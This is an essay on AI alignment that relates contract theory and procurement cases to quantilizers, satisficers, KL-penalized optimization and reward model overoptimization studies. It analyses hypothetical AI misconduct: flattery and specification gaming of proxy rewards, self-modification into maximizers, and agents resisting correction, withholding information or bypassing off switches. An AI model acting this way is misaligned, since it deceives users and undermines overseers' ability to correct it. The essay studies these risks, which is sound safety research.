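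Randomizing helps in both worst-case problems. Carroll suspected that a buyer could do better by choosing the contract at random. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proved this whenever the best linear contract pays a positive share, provided the buyer regards a lottery over contracts as protection against the unknown. Ryan Carey makes a similar point about AI in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019). When there are so many possible plans that each has almost no base probability, any agent that settles on a single plan risks unlimited hidden loss, even if it chose that plan by weighing the proxy against similarity to human behaviour.

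### Where a trusted distribution comes from

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its average error. If a developer chooses q = 0.18 based on an estimate that the hidden cost averages 0.1, but it really averages 1, the guaranteed value falls from 0.90 to about −4.1.

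*Embedded Agency* also cautions that each reduction in q raises the average proxy score, so the system will seem to improve until it fails, possibly without warning. A developer can set q by dividing the base distribution's average hidden cost by the maximum acceptable cost. With an average of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5, q is 0.2. But the developer still has to estimate the average hidden cost, and can't do that from the proxy.

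Two obvious sources for the base distribution are records of what people do and language models trained to imitate people. Either may contain a common fault. The chat assistant flatters in 20 percent of its base replies, but in all of its replies when it acts as a quantilizer with q = 0.2. If each flattering reply has a hidden cost of 1, the expected cost rises from 0.2 to 1, a fivefold increase, which is the most the theorem permits.

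A base distribution that ignores human behaviour is worse than one based on it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers, among other decision rules, using a base distribution that gives every option equal probability. Under such a distribution, plans that humans would find very strange can still be common. If nine out of ten options begin with acquiring resources, an agent choosing completely at random will do so 90 percent of the time.

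### Hidden gains can conceal hidden losses

Taylor's theorem covers proxies that overstate a plan's value, while Carey examines proxies that understate it. In Carey's robust reward problem, an agent's performance is the sum of a known explicit reward and an implicit reward unknown to the agent. The agent also has a distribution of human demonstrations whose average implicit reward is at least −k. The reasoning for this bound is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will usually still do it when demonstrating the task. Carey looks for the strategy that performs best under the least favourable implicit reward.

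| What the designer can assume | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Hidden gains have a limit | Quantilizing |
| Hidden losses have a limit | Maximizing or imitating, depending on the numbers |
| Neither has a limit | Imitating |

If hidden losses are bounded but gains are not, an enormous gain among the plans a quantilizer discards could offset the largest possible loss on every plan it keeps. The quantilizer would then risk the same loss as a maximizer and score lower. If losses are also unbounded, any departure from the demonstrations could be disastrous.

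Even small hidden gains weaken the guarantee. In the earlier example with a normal distribution and k = 0.1, suppose the best 10 percent of plans each have a hidden cost of 1.9 and the other 90 percent each have a hidden gain of 0.1. The average implicit reward is still −0.1, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 now picks only plans with the hidden cost. It achieves a value of about −0.15, compared with the 0.75 guaranteed when there are no hidden gains.

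So the designer has to know something about the proxy's mistakes in both directions. The chat assistant's reward model probably makes both kinds, since it overrates flattery and may underrate a candid reply that persuades the applicant to rewrite the letter. In a narrow task like this, a designer might be able to limit the hidden gains. Doing so would be much harder for an agent whose actions have large effects over many years. According to MIRI, Taylor acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. If half of people's plans do great good unnoticed and the other half do equally great harm, a quantilizer may still do the harm without the good that offset it.

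### Many small decisions

MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a language model chooses each token of its reply from the better half of its base distribution, so that q = 0.5 at every step. No token becomes more than twice as likely, but a particular sequence of 100 tokens could become 2^100 (about 10^30) times as likely. If that sequence is working malicious code, the limit on each token offers almost no protection.

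One response is to quantilize whole plans. The agent draws complete replies, ranks them, and picks at random from the top fraction q, which restores the limit of 1/q for the reply as a whole. An agent that has to decide step by step could use a larger q at each step. To limit the total increase over ten steps to a factor of 10, it would have to choose from the top 79 percent each time, so it would optimize each step very weakly.

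A less restrictive answer works if the decisions are independent and any hidden harm comes from individual decisions. The harms then add up, and the total stays within 1/q times the base level even if the agent quantilizes every decision separately. This assumption may be reasonable for an assistant that answers unrelated questions from different people. It fails for the lines of a program, which may do harm together even if no single line does.

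Quantilizing over whole plans also takes a lot of computation. With q = 0.001, about one draw in a thousand lands in the top fraction, and the system has to complete and score each plan before ranking it. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of posts on the subject, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### A maximizer with a few bits of choice

Another objection, from a 2021 post in the same index, is that a quantilizer is equivalent to a maximizer with limited output. In a long numbered list of plans drawn at random from the base distribution, about one in 1,024 belongs to the top 1/1,024, so a number of roughly ten bits is usually enough to identify such a plan. A maximizer that can output only a number of about that length would therefore do roughly as well as a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024. On this argument, anyone who doubts that restricting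 a superintelligent system's output would make it safe should also doubt that quantilizing would.

The equivalence seems right about performance, but what it implies for safety depends on where the list comes from. If the list is drawn from a trusted base distribution, a plan's chance of appearing among the first 1,024 entries is at most 1,024 times its base probability, so the maximizer has the same limit on hidden harm as the quantilizer. If the maximizer can instead send any ten-bit message, the limit on bits does not stop it from sending the short name of a dangerous program that almost nobody would run.

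The objection does make it easier to see how weak the protection becomes when q is small. Thirty bits of choice correspond to a q of about one in a billion, which allows the hidden harm to grow a billionfold.

### Why a contractor stops at a cap

A simpler way for buyers to moderate an incentive is to cap the bonus, so that it rewards measured output only up to a limit. In the earlier multitask example, with γ = 0.5 and s = 0.5, a full-power bonus made the agent abandon the unmeasured task. If the buyer caps the bonus at 0.33 units of measured effort, the agent puts 0.33 into each task, just as it did at half power. It stops at the cap because further measured work would be tiring and earn nothing.

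A cap can also discourage effort that the buyer wants. Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust contracting with additive noise*, study the idea that linear contracts are reliable because they give the same incentive at every level of output. In their model, the agent sees how lucky it has been before deciding how hard to work. Suppose a salesperson earns commission on up to 100 sales and an unexpected boom brings in 95 of them. Only five more sales would earn commission, whereas an uncapped commission would reward every additional sale.

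An AI agent that has no reason to save effort may not stop at the cap. Suppose a contractor will receive 1,000 if a bridge passes inspection, and has already raised the chance of passing to 0.99. Raising it to 0.9999 would add 9.90 to the expected bonus, so the contractor will skip the extra checks if they take effort the contractor values at 50. An agent that maximizes its chance of passing, and has no reason to save effort, will carry them out and then look for further improvements. It might measure every bolt again, or look for ways to influence the inspector.

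Capping the reward doesn't limit how much the agent optimizes to get it. A penalty on further optimization restores its reason to stop. Suppose that passing scores 1, failing scores 0, and the agent passes 99 percent of the time under the base distribution. With a KL penalty for departing from that distribution, weighted by λ = 1, the agent would raise its pass rate to about 99.6 percent and stop there.

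### What counts as a satisficer

The economist Herbert Simon gave a different reason to stop searching: people have limited information and limited ability to calculate, so finding the best option may take more effort than it is worth. Settling for an option that is good enough is called satisficing, a term Carroll cites from a 1956 paper by Simon. Carroll suggests that real buyers may similarly choose linear contracts because they cannot write down or solve their whole problem exactly. This reason to stop searching becomes weaker for an AI system as computing gets cheaper.

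In discussions of AI, "satisficer" can refer to either of two agents. One maximizes the expected value of a capped score, like the agent that keeps checking the bridge. The other accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong uses the second meaning and notes that an agent of the first kind might obsessively count the paperclips it had already made. A commenter pointed out that an agent of the second kind, with a threshold of 9 expected paperclips, would accept one chance in 10^100 of making 10^101 of them, because the expected number is 10. An agent with a capped score would reject that gamble.

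The definition of a threshold satisficer also does not specify which acceptable plan it will choose. Armstrong later wrote the post "Satisficers' undefined behaviour", which LessWrong's *Satisficer* dates to 2015. A satisficer that considers the simplest plans first might choose something ordinary or a crude plan that does a lot of damage.

A satisficer that draws plans at random from the base distribution until one reaches the threshold is a quantilizer whose q is the fraction of base behaviour that reaches the threshold. In the standard normal example, a threshold of 0.90 corresponds to q = 0.18. A threshold of 4 corresponds to a q of about 0.00003, which allows the hidden cost to rise to more than 30,000 times its level under the base distribution. A fixed threshold therefore gives less protection on harder tasks, while a fixed q gives the same protection on every task but doesn't ensure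 an adequate score.

An agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, works much like this. It explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold and stays there. If 200 states reach the threshold and 10 of them do so only because their readings are corrupt, the agent has a 5 percent chance of ending up in a corrupt state. A maximizer would be certain to end up in one if the highest reading was corrupt. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's average shortfall is close to zero when corrupt states are a small enough share of the total.

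### When a satisficer has a reason to maximize

Armstrong's main argument is that a satisficer that can rewrite itself may turn itself into a maximizer. Whatever the goal, a maximizer's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's, so if reaching the threshold takes a complicated strategy, it may be easier for the satisficer to make this change and leave the strategy to its new self. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their programming very reliably rules this out.

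Several commenters replied, correctly, that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, but one below its threshold can have one. In one commenter's example, Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9 and, if she refuses, 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would wait for the 10 and expect 9, so she rewrites herself as one.

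If Sally could commit to a whole strategy before the coin toss, she would not need to rewrite herself, but she would still have to choose the maximizer's strategy, the only one that reaches her threshold. With a capped score, 9 and 10 would be worth the same to her, so she would again have no reason to change, but she would already be a maximizer of the capped score. Armstrong's argument therefore shows that a satisficer sometimes has a reason to maximize, especially when its threshold is hard to reach, but not that every satisficer will.

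A satisficer could also build a maximizer to do the work. MIRI argues that quantilizers can avoid this problem, because maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but not a good way to quantilize. If one base plan in a million hands control to a maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan. This protection depends on delegation being rare in the base distribution, so it would weaken as people handed more of their decisions to AI agents.

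*Embedded Agency* objects more broadly that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds another agent. If it rewrites itself a thousand times, with a one in 10,000 chance each time of abandoning quantilization, it has about a 10 percent chance of abandoning it at some point. MIRI's reply limits the risk from each decision but doesn't give the agent a reason to remain a quantilizer.

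A contractor would negotiate away the cap on its bonus if it could. The cap survives because the buyer refuses to remove it and a court would enforce the contract. A quantilizer would need a similar outside restraint, since its q lasts only as long as the developer can prevent the agent from changing it.

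## Whether weaker objectives make later correction easier

Developers may want to change an agent's objective once they discover what it left out. Buyers often need to change a contract for the same reason, and Bajari and Tadelis base their case for weak incentives on this. In their model, the contractor builds what the plans describe, without neglecting or damaging anything, but the plans turn out to be wrong, and the cost of correcting them depends on the form of the contract.

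### What a change costs

Suppose a hospital's plans include a corridor too narrow for beds. Under full cost reimbursement, the buyer orders a wider corridor and pays whatever the extra work costs, so the contractor has no reason to object. Under a fixed price, the contractor has promised only the narrow corridor, so the two sides have to agree on a price for the change.

The buyer and contractor may fail to agree because the contractor knows its costs better than the buyer does. Say a wider corridor is worth 100 to the buyer and will cost the contractor either 20 or 80, with equal probability. Suppose the buyer makes a single offer. The contractor will always accept 80, which gains the buyer 20. It will accept 20 only if its cost is 20, so that offer gains the buyer 80 half the time, or 40 on average. The buyer therefore offers 20. If the cost is 80, the corridor stays narrow, although both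 sides could have gained from widening it.

A fixed price gives the contractor more reason to keep costs down. If this saves the buyer 10 and a disputed change costs the buyer 40, the fixed price is worthwhile only when the chance of such a change is below 10/40, or 25 percent.

More detailed plans reduce that chance, but they cost more to draw up for a complex project. The table compares a fixed price with cost reimbursement on rough plans, assuming that changes cause no loss under cost reimbursement.

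| Project and plans | Extra cost of plans | Chance of a change | Net gain from a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, detailed plans | 2 | 5% | 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 |
| Hospital, detailed plans | 12 | 5% | 10 − 12 − 2 = −4 |
| Hospital, outline plans | 4 | 30% | 10 − 4 − 12 = −6 |

The contract should set a fixed price for the warehouse but not for the hospital, whichever plans the buyer chooses. This is a simple example of Bajari and Tadelis's result.

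A fixed price can also reward a contractor for keeping quiet about mistakes in the plans. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003) describes a bidder who alone notices a flaw in the plans and would make $1 million in profit from the resulting change. That bidder can afford to undercut its rivals, so an auction may select the firm with the most to gain from the flaw.

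### How buyers choose in practice

To test the theory, Bajari and colleagues examined 4,087 private building contracts awarded in Northern California between 1995 and 2000. Buyers negotiated 43 percent of them directly with a contractor, invited selected firms to bid for 37 percent, and opened 18 percent to any qualified bidder. Public agencies in the same region, whose rules strongly favour auctions, used open bidding for 97 percent of their projects.

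Private buyers were more likely to negotiate when a project was larger or involved more kinds of work. In the largest sample, doubling both a project's value and its floor area was associated with about 25 percent higher odds of negotiation. In a smaller sample, each additional category of work, such as plumbing or wiring, was associated with about 10 percent higher odds.

These results fit the theory but don't test it directly, because the data don't record whether a contract had a fixed price or how the project turned out. On contract type, Bajari and colleagues rely on industry sources, who report that most negotiated contracts reimburse costs and nearly all auctioned ones have a fixed price. They also concede that buyers may negotiate complex projects for another reason, which is to get the contractor's advice before the design is finished. According to the working paper's summary, auctions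 "perform poorly" when projects are complex, but in the published article Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009) wrote only that auctions "may perform poorly".

The odds that the winning contractor had already appeared in the data were nearly eight times as high when buyers negotiated as when they used open bidding. Weak incentives may therefore work partly because buyers offer them to firms with a reputation to protect.

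Air Force purchases of jet engines show a similar pattern. *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts* (Crocker and Reynolds, 1993) treats gaps in these contracts as deliberate, because a more complete contract leaves less room for opportunism later but takes more resources to write. An earlier thesis, *Relational Contract* (Reynolds, 1989), used 44 observations from 13 contracts with two engine makers. It found that the Air Force settled prices less firmly when delivery was further off and when technological uncertainty, measured by proposals for engineering changes, was greater. The Air Force settled prices more firmly when a company had a worse record of litigated disputes.

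That last result limits what the pattern implies for AI, because it suggests leaving terms open only with an agent that will not exploit the gaps. The sample is also small. Reynolds compared only different kinds of fixed price, such as incentive contracts and prices with a ceiling, so the study does not show how cost reimbursement would have performed.

### Boeing's tanker

The KC-46, a Boeing aircraft that refuels others in flight, is a much-criticized example of a fixed price on a difficult development project. The contract, signed in 2011, set a $4.9 billion ceiling on the government's liability for development. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *KC-46 Program Overruns Reported* gives an early Air Force estimate of $5.85 billion for the likely cost, which would have left Boeing to pay the other $950 million. Boeing's incentive power was 1 above the ceiling because it had to pay all further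 costs itself.

Boeing's losses continued into production. It took another charge of $565 million for the last quarter of 2025, and its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, called the deal "a bad contract for the last decade". Defense News' *Boeing reports $565M loss on KC-46 as firm looks forward to repricing* (2026) puts the total loss at more than $8 billion, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Boeing Gets $2.47 Billion Contract for 15 More KC-46s* at more than $7 billion, and Everstine's *Boeing Reports New KC-46 Charge* at $9.55 billion. Boeing took no charges on any programme in the first quarter of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Boeing Narrows Losses In First Quarter On Strong Defense Showing*.

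Corrections to the KC-46 tanker have been slow. In 2019, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, relayed officials' estimates that Boeing and the Air Force would need three to four years to develop fixes for serious defects, and a few more years to install them in up to 106 aircraft. The Air Force ordered its last 15 tankers under the original contract in November 2026. *Final KC-46 Tankers Under Original Contract With Boeing Ordered By USAF* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Boeing was still trying to fix the camera system that operators use to guide the refuelling boom.

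This looks like the kind of project that Bajari and Tadelis would not put under a fixed price, but it is weak evidence for their explanation. Ortberg attributed most of the latest loss to higher costs on the 767 airframe, not to disputed changes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the technology proved far harder than Boeing expected, and the company had bid too low, hoping to make up the cost. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the tanker might have had the same defects for just as long, with the government paying for the overrun.

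### The case for fixed prices

The tanker contract's fixed price and its clause requiring Boeing to correct deficiencies protected the government from some cost increases, and GAO listed both among the lessons that could benefit other programmes. Officials still expected the Air Force's own share of the cost of the fixes to exceed $300 million. The Air Force also used a strong incentive to get the defects corrected, since it could withhold 20 percent of the payment for each aircraft until Boeing fixed them.

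A fixed-price contract is also easier to auction, and an auction gives taxpayers some protection against favouritism. Bajari and colleagues, who want public agencies to have more freedom to negotiate, acknowledge this risk and cite a software contract worth about $100 million that California awarded to Oracle without bidding. Newspapers later alleged that lobbying had influenced the decision.

US policy has not settled on one side. The FAR's exception for cost reimbursement covers much the same projects as Bajari and Tadelis's theory, and the DFARS starts from equal sharing for defence incentive contracts. The Air Force announced in 2025 that it would buy 75 more tankers, and in 2026 Boeing was preparing to set a new price for them. As the only bidder, Boeing will have a chance to negotiate the profit it did not make on the first contract.

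### Correcting a trained model

In AI, the counterpart of a change order is a correction to the system's objective. A developer might discover that the chat assistant's reward model overrates flattery, revise the scores and retrain the assistant. A contractor can refuse extra work until the buyer agrees to pay for it, but the assistant has no such right. The developer therefore has nothing to renegotiate, and the main drawback that Bajari and Tadelis attribute to strong incentives disappears.

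Mild optimization can still make retraining easier. In the earlier example, training on the flawed score leaves about 60 percent of the assistant's replies candid at λ = 1, but only one in 5,500 at λ = 10. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the replies that a model produces, so at λ = 10 the developer would have to generate thousands of replies to get a candid one to reward under the corrected score.

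The developer can get around this by training the assistant directly on candid replies written by people, or by going back to a saved copy of the base model and starting again with the corrected score. Both cost money, but neither requires the assistant's agreement. A buyer has no equivalent of the saved copy. So for systems that cannot interfere with their own training, ease of correction is a modest reason to choose a small λ.

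### Buying out a strategic agent

The comparison with renegotiation is closer if an AI system can resist correction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call systems "strongly strategic" if they might manipulate people, alter their own hardware or evade shutdown to protect their current reward. They suggest that such a system may have to be "bought out" of its first objective, as a contractor has to be paid to give up a contract that favours it.

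Suppose an agent runs a warehouse and its objective counts parcels shipped. It expects to ship 10 million if its objective stays the same. Its developers notice that it is endangering the staff and want to give it a new objective, under which it would ship 4 million. Measured by its present objective, the correction loses 6 million parcels. That objective gives no weight to staff safety, so a buyout has to at least make up for the loss with something the agent already values.

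Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on contract theory to point out that the first agreement sets the terms for bargaining over the second. A developer who expects to make corrections should therefore design the first objective with the buyout in mind. If the warehouse agent's objective counted only this week's parcels, the agent would lose far less from a correction. The first objective also gives the agent a reason to strengthen its bargaining position before then, perhaps by making itself hard to replace or withholding information that would show why a correction is needed.

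Developers can arrange a buyout in advance by crediting the agent with exactly what it would lose. If the warehouse agent receives a credit of 6 million parcels whenever its developers change its objective, it will be indifferent to the change. With a credit of only 5 million, it would still prefer to resist, and with 7 million it would have a reason to provoke a correction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that Soares and colleagues and Armstrong, in earlier work on this problem, were not optimistic about building powerful systems that would neither resist changes to their rewards nor manipulate them.

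This credit is the closest AI equivalent to cost reimbursement. A reimbursed contractor accepts changes because its payment rises with the work, so it loses nothing by them. It also makes little effort to cut costs, but that isn't why it accepts the changes. In a contract, lowering b causes both effects, so they are easy to confuse. In an AI system, one can occur without the other, because an agent that pursues its objective mildly can still lose something when it is corrected, and correction need not disadvantage an agent that pursues its objective as hard as possible.

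### Three ways to weaken the warehouse agent

Scaling down the reward doesn't help, because a maximizer makes the same choice at any scale. The buyout still costs 6 million parcels.

With a KL penalty, the scale does matter. Suppose the agent can only resist or comply, would resist once in 100,000 times under the base distribution, and scores 6 points more for resisting.

| Optimization strength λ | Chance of resisting |
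|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 62% |

A small λ can make resistance to correction rare even when resisting scores higher, but this depends on how much higher. If resisting scored 20 points more, the agent would resist almost every time at λ = 1. A developer who relies on the penalty therefore needs to limit the scores as well.

A satisficer's response to correction depends on its threshold. With a threshold of 9 million parcels, the warehouse agent would resist as firmly as a maximizer, because it would ship only 4 million if it accepted the correction. With a threshold of 3 million, accepting and resisting both meet it, so the agent might choose either. A low threshold removes the need to resist, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to comply. The threshold also has to be set low before anyone knows how large a correction the agent will need.

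In any one choice, a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to resist correction as an action drawn from its base distribution. If the base rate is 1 in 100,000 and q = 0.1, the quantilizer's rate is at most 1 in 10,000, however many parcels are at stake. Over 5,000 separate choices at that maximum rate, though, the chance that it resists at least once is about 39 percent, and a single success might be enough to prevent later corrections.

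The base rate may also be much higher. People often hide mistakes from their managers or argue against being replaced, and a base distribution drawn from human behaviour will include such habits. If 2 percent of base plans involve some resistance, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could resist 20 percent of the time.

### An agent that is unsure what people want

The off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) gives an agent a reason to accept correction without weakening its pursuit of the objective. A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or wait for a person who may switch it off. Its objective is to do what the person wants, but it is uncertain what that is.

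Suppose the robot assigns a 60 percent chance to the action being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent chance to it being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, the person will allow the action when it is good and prevent it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The robot leaves the off switch alone because the person's decision provides information about whether the action is good.

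The strength of the robot's objective does not affect this choice. If every value were divided by a hundred, waiting would still be three times as good as going ahead. If the robot were instead certain that the action was worth 2, waiting could never be better than acting. If the person also made the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, waiting would be worth only 1.8, and the robot would prefer to bypass the switch at any scale of reward.

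Human error still matters when the robot is uncertain, though less. Waiting is worth 5 if the person decides correctly 90 percent of the time, but is no better than acting if the person's accuracy falls to 60 percent. People therefore need good information about what the robot is doing, and much of it may have to come from the robot. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole to point out a possible conflict. An agent has less reason to investigate its options if its principal has both the authority and the knowledge to overrule it, so the agent might learn less when its overseer is better informed.

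The robot also has less reason to wait as it learns. Once it is 99 percent sure the action is good, acting is worth 9.8, while waiting for the person, who is right 90 percent of the time, is worth 8.9. If the robot has interpreted its evidence correctly, bypassing the person does little harm. But if its designers gave it a mistaken way of inferring what people want, it may become confident in the wrong objective and resist the correction that would have exposed the mistake.

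## What experiments show when optimization strength is varied

If the procurement advice carries over to AI, the best optimization strength should be lower when the proxy is worse. A developer with a poor reward model should stop early or heavily penalize departures from the base distribution, while one with a good reward model could optimize much harder. To test this, researchers need proxies of varying quality. They also need to measure the true objective at every optimization strength, which developers usually cannot do.

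### A reward model in place of people

Collecting human ratings at every optimization strength would be very expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model instead of people and treated its score, the "gold" score, as the true objective. This gold model, which had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared 100,000 pairs of replies. The researchers used 90,000 of the comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

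The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. Two simple curves describe the results, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

gain from best-of-N = d × (α − δ × d)

gain from reinforcement learning = d × (α − δ × ln d)

Roughly, α is how much early optimization helps, and δ is how quickly the benefit wears off. For best-of-N with α = 1 and δ = 0.5, the gain peaks at 0.5, at a KL divergence of 1, which is about what choosing the best of 6 replies gives. If δ is 0.25 instead, the gain peaks at 1, at a divergence of 4, or the best of about 150 replies. In both cases, the gain falls to zero at four times the divergence where it peaks. With reinforcement learning, the gain lasts longer, until about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak.

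Larger proxies had a smaller δ, so their gold scores peaked later and higher, as predicted. Gao and colleagues chose the curve for best-of-N using samples of up to 1,000 replies, and it still fitted when they tried 60,000.

More training data helped too, though the effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than guessing. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, but four times as much fresh data improved it substantially.

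### Noise does not explain the peak

A proxy can be bad without producing a peak, as in the earlier example of clarity and flattery. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the gold score keeps rising however far the optimization goes. More noise only makes it rise more slowly.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary replies that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. So the prediction needs a narrower meaning of "worse". The best strength is lower when the proxy misleads more at high scores, which isn't the same as being less accurate on average.

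A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from being optimized than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, but the researchers compared only two sizes and did not think either model could deliberately manipulate its reward model.

### What the KL penalty added

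In the same experiments, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early. At any given KL divergence, the penalized model had a higher proxy score than the unpenalized one but no higher gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty can limit how far the model moves, but it doesn't produce better replies at a given divergence.

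KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Both the rise and the fall in the gold score took far more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-N. A KL limit that suits one method could therefore be much too tight or too loose for the other.

Collecting new ratings during training may help more than softening the optimization. Gao and colleagues consider a developer who splits training into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one. If α and δ stayed the same and the distances added up, the gain would be d × (α − δ × ln(d/k)). Under this formula, two stages double both the best distance and the gain at that distance, compared with one. They did not test this, and they expect it to fail once k is large enough. The formula suggests that a developer who can correct the proxy during training should optimize more in total.

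### How much optimization the data can support

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between replies, without a separate reward model. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of replies did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so developers cannot rely on fixing one known fault in the proxy to prevent it.

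*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* takes up the question that Gao and colleagues left open, which is how the best strength depends on the amount of data. Its model treats optimization as choosing among replies whose true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of possible replies that suit a given prompt, the gain is at most

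σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

If p is 1 percent, 600 comparisons can support a divergence of about 2.6, and diverging further cannot raise this limit on the gain. With 300,000 comparisons, the supported divergence is about 8.7. So 500 times as much data supports a little over three times the divergence and raises the limit on the gain by about 84 percent.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. With the smallest proxy, the best gold score closely followed the square root of ln M (R² = 0.992). A curve that rose with the square root of M fitted much worse (R² = 0.803). A milder form of selection, which favours high-scoring replies without always choosing the top one, gave almost the same fit (R² = 0.991) as best-of-N. The pattern also held when noise reversed about a third of the comparisons.

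These fits concern how high the gold score gets at its peak. They are weaker evidence for the recommended KL divergence, which comes from the theory, and best-of-N with at most 8,192 replies reaches a divergence of only about 8. The study also did not use human raters or train the language model. Under the formula, too much optimization brings no benefit but does no harm, so the formula does not explain why the gold score falls, and a developer cannot use it to estimate how harmful overshooting would be.

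### Quantilizers in three simulated tasks

Quantilizers come with a proof about hidden harm, but the proof does not show how much useful performance they keep. Carey tested them on three tasks, each with a deliberately flawed proxy:

| Task | Proxy | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a car out of a valley | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
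| Making a one-legged robot hop | How far it leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video pinball | The game's score, which ignores a ban on one trick | Trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points |

Carey ranked recorded human attempts by the proxy and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction q, with q ranging from 0.5 down to 0.01. The quantilizers achieved better true scores than the maximizer in all three tasks. Only the hopping robot quantilizer with q = 0.01 did clearly better than a network that imitated all the attempts. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that network.

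So there was little useful middle ground between imitation and maximization. The one clear success came from the smallest q, while more moderate settings on the same task barely improved on imitation. The pinball result is especially awkward because pinball was the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied.

A shortage of examples may explain some of this. Carey had 380 recorded games of pinball, so the top 1 percent would be about four games, compared with about 38 attempts for the hopping robot. Smaller values of q did not consistently raise even the proxy score in pinball, which suggests that the network failed to reproduce the games it was supposed to imitate. That would be a practical problem with quantilizing rather than a flaw in the theorem. The result is also old and comes from small systems, whereas a language model can generate as many examples as a developer will pay for.

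### Errors that a KL penalty cannot contain

A KL penalty works well only if very high scores are rare enough in the base distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution.

Suppose the chance that a base reply scores above t is 1/t². One reply in 100 million then scores above 10,000. If a model gives such replies once in every 1,000 conversations, its average score rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the base distribution is only about 0.01. If it instead gives replies scoring above a million once in every 100,000 conversations, its average score still rises by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.00015. With normally distributed scores, a gain of 10 would require a divergence of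 50.

If those scores are errors, the model scores far higher than the base model but is no more useful, since it behaves normally nearly all the time. Reducing λ doesn't solve the problem, because the formula for the best distribution multiplies each probability by e^(λ × score), and with a heavy-tailed score these products add up to infinity for every λ above zero. Selecting only replies that score above a very high threshold doesn't help either. As the threshold rises, almost all the replies that pass get their high scores from errors, so their average true value falls back to that of the base distribution.

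In the opposite case, where errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues also prove that true value rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. The developer should then optimize as hard as possible. Whether a moderate λ is best therefore depends on what happens between these two cases, such as whether errors become more closely tied to harm as scores rise.

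To find out which case is realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of ordinary replies looked roughly normally distributed. An automated search found strings that the larger model overrated, but the base model was extremely unlikely to write them. Using the best of these strings 1 percent of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

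This suggests that a KL penalty was adequate for those reward models, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of reward. For example, a trading agent rewarded for profit might have a small chance of recording an enormous gain because of an accounting error. A bounded reward would rule out this particular failure.

### Penalizing unfamiliar situations

Chi-squared divergence can penalise rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends it. It averages the ratio of new to old probabilities and subtracts 1, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. If a system comes to use a one-in-a-million exploit half the time, its KL divergence is about 6.2 and its chi-squared divergence is about 250,000. The paper uses the square root of the chi-squared divergence as the penalty, which is still about 500 in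 this example.

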